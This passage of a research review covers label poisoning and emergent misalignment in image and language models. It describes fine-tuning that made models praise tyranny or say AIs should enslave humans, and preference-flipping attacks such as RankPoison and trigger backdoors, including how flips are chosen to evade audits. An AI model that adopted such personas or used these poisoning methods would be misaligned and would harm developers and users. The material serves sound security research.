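Real photographs do not follow a normal distribution, but the first-layer filters of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 still came close to alignment, with both random and correct labels. Maennel and colleagues also built filters from the statistics of the images, without any pre-training. When all three convolutional layers of a small network started from these filters, its test accuracy was 40% after 100 training steps, against 31% with ordinary random weights, and 56% against 53% after 1,000 steps. The filters did as well as three layers taken from a network trained on random labels, which suggests that the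 benefit came from the images rather than the random labels.

Later layers can cancel this benefit. In a second VGG16 experiment, with 50 random classes and a different scale of initial weights, pre-training slowed training on the next task. VGG16's neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, and after the switch, many neurons in the later layers began to output zero for almost every image. A neuron that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so it cannot recover, and the network has less capacity for the new task. In smaller networks, making the layers wider reduced the problem.

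Pre-training sped up later training but lowered final test accuracy on correct labels in both VGG16 experiments, although a few other runs showed a slight improvement. The evidence of a benefit is weaker for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Pre-training tends to enlarge the weights, which alone can change the speed of later training, so Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original size. They did not do this for ResNet-18, which was the only architecture that benefited in one of their two sets of ImageNet experiments.

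Maennel and colleagues compared only with random starting weights, not with a backbone trained on correct labels, and never transferred a network from one dataset to another. Their work does help to show where damage is likely, because they found that early layers can learn from the images despite the labels. This agrees with Fan and Li's finding that most mislabelled images move to the wrong class only in the later stages of a network.

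### Larger datasets and language models

The in-domain gain and the out-of-domain loss both held when Chen and colleagues went from about one million labelled images to 27 million captioned ones. The larger set is still small compared with LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion image-text pairs used to train public CLIP models. Chen and colleagues expect both effects to continue at larger scales but have not tested this.

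Work on language models from 2025 and 2026 addresses a related question but is not a replication. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so corrupting the text changes the inputs as well as the targets. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), random noise in 20% of the data raised the prediction loss by only about 1%. However, the paper also describes a model with a lower loss whose accuracy on later tasks was 1.5% worse. A small change in pre-training loss is therefore poor evidence that later tasks are unaffected.

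*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) simulated pre-training with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2. The noise changed the model's starting point for reinforcement learning (training on rewards) but had little effect on how much further training it needed. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) still describes the noise tolerance of large language models during pre-training as underexplored.

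Pre-training an image model without labels prevents wrong labels from affecting that stage, though they can still affect later training that uses labels. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pre-training on the images of a noisy dataset without their labels improved both later accuracy and the detection of label errors.

### From random noise to chosen flips

Chen and colleagues came closest to imitating an attacker's choice of labels when they corrupted only the labels in ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-100 classes, at rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. A little noise still helped on in-domain tasks, but on tasks related to the corrupted classes, the benefit ended and accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate. This suggests that damage concentrates around the mislabelled classes, as an attacker would want.

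However, an attacker can make a wrong label the most common one in a class, which random noise practically never does. When 30% of ImageNet's labels are random, each of the 999 wrong classes receives only about 0.03% of the images in any one class, so the correct label remains by far the most common. An attacker who could change 5% of the labels could relabel every image in 50 of the 1,000 classes. If they labelled every ambulance "minivan", for example, the labels would not train the backbone to tell the two apart. It might learn the difference anyway, because other classes, such as police vans, require similar features. If it did not, accuracy on later tasks involving ambulances would suffer.

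There are also reasons to expect chosen flips to do less general damage. A model can learn a consistent rule about ambulances without memorising single images, which could leave its features for dogs and buildings almost unchanged. The hospital group's backbone was also pre-trained on correct labels, and its fine-tuning is much shorter than the 600 epochs Chen and colleagues used for the ResNet-50.

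The improvement at 5% noise is not evidence that an attack would be harmless. If Chen and colleagues are right that scattered mistakes help by making the features use more directions, there is no particular reason to expect an attack's concentrated mistakes to have the same effect.

### An error that the average hides

All these results are averages, and a targeted error can be severe without changing an average much. Suppose a later task has 100 equally common classes, and the poisoned backbone reduces accuracy on one of them from 90% to 10%. Accuracy on the whole task falls by 0.8 points. If this is one of fourteen tasks and the others are unaffected, the overall average falls by less than 0.06 points. That is within the range of differences between the 0% and 5% backbones in the NMTune table.

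Singular values can also fail to reveal a targeted error. If an attack made the backbone swap the features of trucks and deer, image for image, the rows of F would be reordered but its singular values would stay the same, and so would SVE and LSVR. CKA would detect the swap because it compares how two backbones relate the same images to each other. A more direct test would train identical new heads on a clean and a poisoned backbone and count, for every pair of classes, how often each model mistakes one for the other.

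## Wrong answers in language model fine-tuning

A chat model's labels are written answers instead of classes. Fine-tuning pairs each prompt x with an answer made up of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, and minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Language model fine-tuning applies the cross-entropy loss once per token, so a single wrong answer can contain dozens of wrong targets. Because a chat model uses the same backbone and head for every subject, training it on wrong answers about one subject can change its answers about another without a second round of fine-tuning.

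Studies of this effect pair ordinary prompts with wrong or harmful answers. They usually replace all the answers, because researchers designed them to study how a model generalises from narrow training, not to imitate a small covert attack. An attacker who controls a few hundred answers among thousands of correct ones is in a weaker position, and only the experiments with mixed data begin to test this case.

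### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in a 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code. The requests do not mention security, and every answer consists only of code with a security flaw. One answer copies a file as requested but gives everyone on the system permission to change it. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

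Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

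The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens on ordinary questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the model. The same training produced them about 50% of the time in GPT-4.1, rarely in GPT-3.5 and almost never in GPT-4o-mini. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the rate stayed below 10%.

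Three control sets show which part of the data matters, and none of them led to similar misalignment on the standard questions. The secure set pairs the same requests with safe code. The jailbreak set trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The educational set keeps the insecure answers but has the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

The secure set is the right comparison for label-only poisoning because only the answers differ. It also rules out training on code in itself as the cause. In the educational set, the answers stay the same and the prompts differ. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by an answer matters, since giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests malice, while supplying it on request does not.

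### Bad advice in smaller models

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) introduced three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. One answer recommends vinegar for a child who has swallowed bleach, and another treats a helmet and life jacket as optional for whitewater kayaking. According to Betley and colleagues, these sets led to misalignment rates of up to 40% in open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The advice sets are therefore more effective than insecure code at causing misalignment in models of this size.

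A tiny change to the weights was enough. Turner and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 1 on a single weight matrix. U is then one column, u, and V is one row, vᵀ, so the adapted layer computes

Mx + u(vᵀx)

The adapter can only move the layer's output along u, by an amount that depends on the input. For the earlier example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it would have 8,192 adjustable numbers. That seems too few to teach a model many separate kinds of harmful behaviour, so they probably strengthen something the model had already learned.

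Fine-tuning on more blatantly harmful advice does not necessarily make a model more misaligned. In experiments on Qwen2.5, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after sports advice, although raters found the sports advice the most explicitly harmful and the medical advice the least. Insecure code, which was even less explicitly harmful, had almost no effect.

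*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the experiment on GPT-4o to eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. It used 6,000 generated questions per subject, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment on 44 test questions, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones, partly because the obvious ones sometimes produced absurd replies that the grader counted as incoherent. An attacker would presumably prefer subtle errors, since a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

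### How OpenAI found the persona features

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the vectors it computes at one layer, as a sum of a few recurring components:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here a is the activation vector, b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction of component i. The number zᵢ measures how active component i is, and it is zero for most components on any given token. Researchers call the components latents or features. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, and Wang and colleagues trained it on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data.

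They ran the 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased. They kept the top 1,000 and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token:

a → a + αdᵢ

A positive α strengthens the latent and a negative α weakens it. For the most promising latents, they chose the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This left the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

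The most powerful latent was number 10, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text, and on role-play jailbreak prompts in chat data. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Strengthening latent 10 made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any training on wrong answers. Weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the datasets examined.

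### What steering establishes about cause

The first steering result shows that a strong enough push along one direction causes misalignment, and the second shows that a push the other way can reduce it in the fine-tuned models. Together they are much better evidence than a correlation, although Wang and colleagues chose these latents because they steered well. The finding that the same latents worked on models trained on different subjects is more persuasive.

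Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. They searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pre-training and that fine-tuning on wrong answers only amplifies them.

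However, weakening a feature might suppress harmful answers regardless of their cause. A stricter test would be to remove the feature during fine-tuning and check whether misalignment still develops. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues used SAE features to restrict fine-tuning in this way in 2025, which reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The misalignment caused by fine-tuning therefore seems to depend heavily on such features, but some can still develop in other ways.

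Latent 10 does not account for every kind of misbehaviour either. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Strengthening a sarcasm latent did increase falsehoods. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

### One direction or several

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. It takes a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned answers and subtracts its average activations on aligned ones. The result is a vector v, the misalignment direction. Adding v induces misalignment. To remove it, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it,

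a → a − (a · v̂)v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the directions Soligo and colleagues found in models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) As *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes, a direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another. That is good evidence of a shared representation, but it does not show that the same attention heads or neurons produce it in each model.

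Li and colleagues dispute how widely the direction is shared. They extracted directions from Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training on more varied data, and averaged the similarities across layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
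| Qwen | medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice, the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The two medical sets have the same content, but rewriting the advice as code lowers the similarity to 0.46, so the direction partly reflects the form of the training data. Li and colleagues also found that removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it.

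This appears to conflict with the OpenAI result, where latent 10 became more active after training on either code or advice. However, the studies used different models, and their methods measure slightly different things. A difference between averages includes everything that separates the two groups of answers, such as style and topic, while an SAE is meant to split these into separate components. A partly shared mechanism would fit both results, since the GPT-4o version trained on code had the most distinctive set of active latents in the OpenAI study.

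### Mixing correct answers with wrong ones

Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the training set at 6,000 examples. GPT-4o first became misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. At lower shares its misalignment score was zero, though latent 10 was already noticeably more active at 5%. They warn that 25% is not a safe lower limit.

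Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much such a threshold depends on the test. They mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat answers. On the standard eight questions, average misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, misalignment rose to 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment in this format.

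The balance argument from the start of the report helps explain this. The model can easily distinguish a coding request from a chat, so the chat answers train it to behave well in chats but do little to correct what it learned from the code. The Python format makes a chat question look more like a coding request.

The same reasoning may explain why GPT-4o became misaligned on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code in Wang and colleagues' study but not with 90% in Dubiński and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues mixed in secure code, which doesn't train the model to answer ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed in chats, which closely resemble the test. The share of wrong data needed to cause misalignment therefore depends on the correct data as well as the wrong data.

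Dubiński and colleagues also created a set of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on versions in which poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The model trained on the 20% version gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. As in the film studio example, the wrong labels cover a whole recognisable group. The attacker gets something like a backdoor without adding a trigger to any prompt, though it works only some of the time.

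None of these experiments used examples individually selected to cause the most harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful answers cause much more misalignment than others, that methods for tracing behaviour to training data can find the most influential ones, and that these differ between models. An attacker who knew which model a victim would fine-tune might therefore need fewer wrong answers than these thresholds suggest.

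### Repair with correct answers

To reverse the damage, Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it again on correct ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, or about 140 answers, secure code had reduced misalignment to 0.1% and correct health advice to 0.5%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

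This second fine-tuning has the same structure as the laboratory's reuse of the hospital group's model, with code as task A and health advice as task B. Carry-over on the main test was small, but on broader tests some harmful behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Correct answers on an unrelated task mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading, but did less to undo the model's training on the original task.

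Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o further on up to 10,000 helpful chat answers. After all 10,000, it passed the standard test almost perfectly. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on the ordinary questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The extra training removed nearly all of the effect that this test can detect. Backdoors that attackers design to survive further training are harder to remove.

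The speed of repair may depend on superficial differences between the datasets. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples reversed most of the misalignment, and later training on risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, training on risky advice could make the repaired model misaligned again.

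Their abstract states that rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. But the experiments they describe support a narrower conclusion, that the apparent lasting protection came from the longer answers.

### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o but found it in few open models. They trained 12 open models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, with two random seeds each. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code, so a larger difference means more misalignment from insecure code.

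| Model | Weights, in billions | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant misalignment. Only the first two models in the table were significantly misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent misalignment requires more than about 200 billion weights.

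That threshold cannot apply to wrong answers in general. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the earlier experiments with advice found high rates of misalignment in models with 14 billion weights. Some of the medical result may reflect the task itself, because several test categories concern harm and safety. Truthfulness, which is less directly related to the advice, fell in only seven of the 12 models.

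Schreiber and Goldstein also disagree with Betley and colleagues about early stopping. Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training and doubted that stopping early would let a model learn the task without becoming misaligned. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that showed an effect, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. They found no such checkpoint with reckless medical advice.

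The checkpoints reported as safe may not be safe, since a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. An early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained model when given adversarial prompts.

Misalignment rates are hard to compare across studies that use different questions, judges and cut-offs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them all with the same procedure. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and checked whether a model had simply become less capable. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some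 differences between models may be due to chance.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pre-training, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning set more likely, which lowers the loss. The same persona then affects unrelated answers. This explanation fits the steering results and the small size of the adapters that can cause misalignment.

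Betley and colleagues' account of implied intent is compatible with personas, since a malicious persona could explain deliberately flawed code. But their educational control is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training on that set and found 7.1% misalignment when the test questions also mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% in the same test.

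*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, which supports this view, but they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found misalignment in a Qwen model that had received no safety training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

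Li and colleagues explain the effect as ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine distance between the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts and its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, both of which make the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

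Distance predicts where the harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on wrong medical advice leads to praise for tyrants instead of more wrong facts. A persona could explain this. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches completely to an evil persona, because models that they prompted to act evil gave harmful answers regardless of distance. Their results are still consistent with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens mainly on prompts similar to the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues observed with code and fish.

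## Flipped preference labels and wrong rewards

After training a chat model on written answers, developers usually tune it on preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. This choice is the label, so an annotator who lies about which answer is better corrupts the training target without changing any text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the votes train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). It is typically a copy of the chat model with a single linear output in place of its last layer. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores, the margin m, into the probability that a person prefers y:

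P(y preferred to z) = σ(m), with m = r(x, y) − r(x, z) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The chat model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the votes themselves. It relies on the fact that the chat model π with the best balance of score and penalty satisfies

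r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π_ref is the model before preference tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels out of the margin. Writing y_w for the answer that won the vote and y_l for the one that lost, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

### How flips change the margin

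*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) represents the vote as w = 1 if y won and w = −1 if z won. The loss for both methods is −log σ(wm), so flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin m in the loss. A vote for y pulls m up with strength σ(−m), and a vote for z pulls it down with strength σ(m).

The balance argument for class labels applies here too. If everyone prefers y and an attacker flips a random share r of the votes, σ(m) settles at 1 − r, so the best-fitting margin is

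m = log((1 − r) / r)

This is about 2.2 with 10% of votes flipped and 0.4 with 40%. It reaches zero only when half the votes are flipped, so y stays ahead until then. Without flips there is no balance, so the margin keeps growing as long as training continues.

Human preferences are often divided, so fewer flips in one direction are needed to reverse the majority. If 60 of 100 honest voters prefer y to z, flipping 11 of their votes gives z a majority of 51 to 49.

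As in the film studio example, an attacker can also concentrate the flips on one subject, such as a particular vaccine, and make the margin negative for that subject. Correct votes about recipes or holidays do little to restore the margin, because answers on those subjects have different features.

### Promoting a single answer

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how few flipped labels would make a reward model favour one target answer. They built the reward model from Meta's open language model LLaMA-7B and trained it on about 30,000 comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful answer. The target was the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. They then flipped labels on the answers most similar to the target, measuring similarity by features or by the clean model's scores.

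Flipping about 90 votes (0.3%) gave the attack a 100% success rate and barely lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the data. The comparisons cover relatively few prompts and answers, so many comparisons involve something close to the target, and an attacker can reverse most of the relevant votes with few flips. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation.

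They also trained a chat model with poisoned reward models. Without an attack, the chat model picked a randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of votes flipped and 99% with 5%. The flipped votes affected the chat model only through the reward model's scores, so another developer who used the same reward model would probably give their chat model the same preference.

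The attack was less effective on other data. On comparisons of Amazon reviews, it had to flip 5% of the labels to reach 100% success. On two of the three simulated robots, flipping 10% succeeded only slightly more than half the time. The attack's effectiveness also depended on the type of reward model. On the Amazon data, it had to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100% success against a linear model, twice as many as against a three-layer network using the same kind of text features.

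Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the language data, including deleting unusual comparisons and those with a high loss, but none had a significant effect, even when only 0.3% of the labels were flipped. Preference labels are harder to audit than labels on photographs of dogs and cats, because an unusual preference may be someone's honest opinion.

### Flips that make answers longer

An attacker may want something less conspicuous than a harmful answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, who are not the OpenAI group behind the persona features, tried to make a chat model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. Their method, RankPoison, chooses votes to flip in three steps:

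- It finds comparisons in which the shorter answer won.
- It keeps those with the smallest margins under a clean reward model, up to a quarter of the dataset.
- It flips the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step limits the side effects. Flipping a vote with margin m changes its loss by m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. When the margin is small, an honest annotator could also easily have voted the other way, so these flips should be hard to spot.

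Wang and colleagues compared RankPoison with randomly flipping 5% of labels among comparisons that the shorter answer had won. The random flips therefore also favoured longer answers.

| Measure | No flips | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
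| Reward model's accuracy on safety votes | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

Random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers without changing the reward model's accuracy on safety votes. RankPoison lowered that accuracy slightly but led to fewer harmful answers than random flips did. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy would miss the worse of the two safety problems.

RankPoison can also plant a backdoor by flipping preference labels alone. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on prompts that contained the word "How", so the trigger was already in the data, as in the clean-image backdoors. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one for 70.2% of questions that began with "How" and 54.4% of other prompts.

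Kusaka and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get the same effect with fewer flips. For a linear reward model on frozen features, let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and θᵢ the share of votes for the first answer. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)dᵢ = Σᵢ θᵢdᵢ

The votes affect the reward model only through the sum on the right, so any two sets of votes with the same sum produce the same model. If length were the only feature, flipping one comparison with a difference of 200 tokens would change the sum as much as flipping ten with a difference of 20 tokens each. When there are far more comparisons than features, many sets of votes share the same sum, and the attacker can look for the set that requires the fewest flips.

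They started from RankPoison's 5% flips and trained three chat models with DPO, which also changes the features. The search cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800. It cut none on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. With 30% fewer flips on the largest dataset, the increase in answer length for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 55% to 27%.

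### Harmful answers on every subject

A much more ambitious attacker might want to make a chat model harmful in general. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this with DPO on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 42,537 comparisons from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset.

Their best-known result, that 0.5% of the data is enough, comes from an attack that flips the vote and also adds a trigger to the end of the prompt, so it is not label-only poisoning. With about 212 selected comparisons, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.26 when the attacker chose the comparisons at random. Every vote on a triggered prompt is wrong, so the correct votes on ordinary prompts do little to counteract the attack.

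An attacker who could only flip votes had to flip about 25% of the dataset, or more than 10,000 votes, even when selecting them carefully. On Mistral 7B, this had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which removes all information about which answer people prefer. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack of this size impractical.

The difference between Wu and colleagues' 0.3% and this 25% comes mainly from the attacker's goal. An attacker promoting one answer needs wrong labels to outweigh correct ones only among similar answers, but making a model harmful on every subject requires this almost everywhere.

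Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the correct votes, then flipped those with the largest margins, whereas RankPoison flips those with the smallest. A flipped vote with margin m pushes the model away from the original preference with strength σ(m), so large margins have the strongest effect. Small margins are better for an attacker who wants to leave safety unchanged. The selected comparisons vary by model. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

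All these attackers have to work with comparisons that somebody else wrote. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes a stronger attacker, who can insert new pairs of answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes another difficulty with flipping labels, which is that the effect of a single flip on the final model is hard to predict.

### Votes from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with an ordinary chatbot account, who can write prompts and vote on replies but cannot write the answers that enter the training data. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies, for instance that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such animal exists. The attacker then upvotes the false reply whenever the model gives it. This goes slightly beyond label-only poisoning because the attacker also writes the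 prompt.

The coin matters because training needs examples of the false reply, which the model would rarely produce by itself. In tests of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false reply 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta, another open chat model, 68%.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them poisoned. They mostly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from upvotes and downvotes on single answers. In a multiple-choice test, Zephyr chose the false claim about invented animals 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. When the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt, Zephyr chose the false claim 65% of the time.

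The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones gave a 73% success rate, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does not cancel the attack because it pushes the weights in unrelated directions. Label flips on a single subject exploit the same weakness. A provider with millions of votes could therefore be less safe than the attacker's tiny share of them suggests.

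The multiple-choice results overstate how well the attack would work in normal use. Zephyr went back to its earlier answers on open questions about invented animals or financial news, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack was also much weaker with DPO than with KTO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

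Insecure code was the exception. After the standard attack with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of Zephyr's answers to open coding tasks contained code that switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

### Rewards for wrong answers in mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human votes with an automatic check. For example, the model answers a mathematics problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the result matches a stored answer and 0 otherwise. Anyone who changes the stored answers therefore changes which results are rewarded.

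In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, with five kinds of reward. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
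| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the third reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and labeled that answer as correct. Every label was therefore wrong, but accuracy still rose by 24.1 points.

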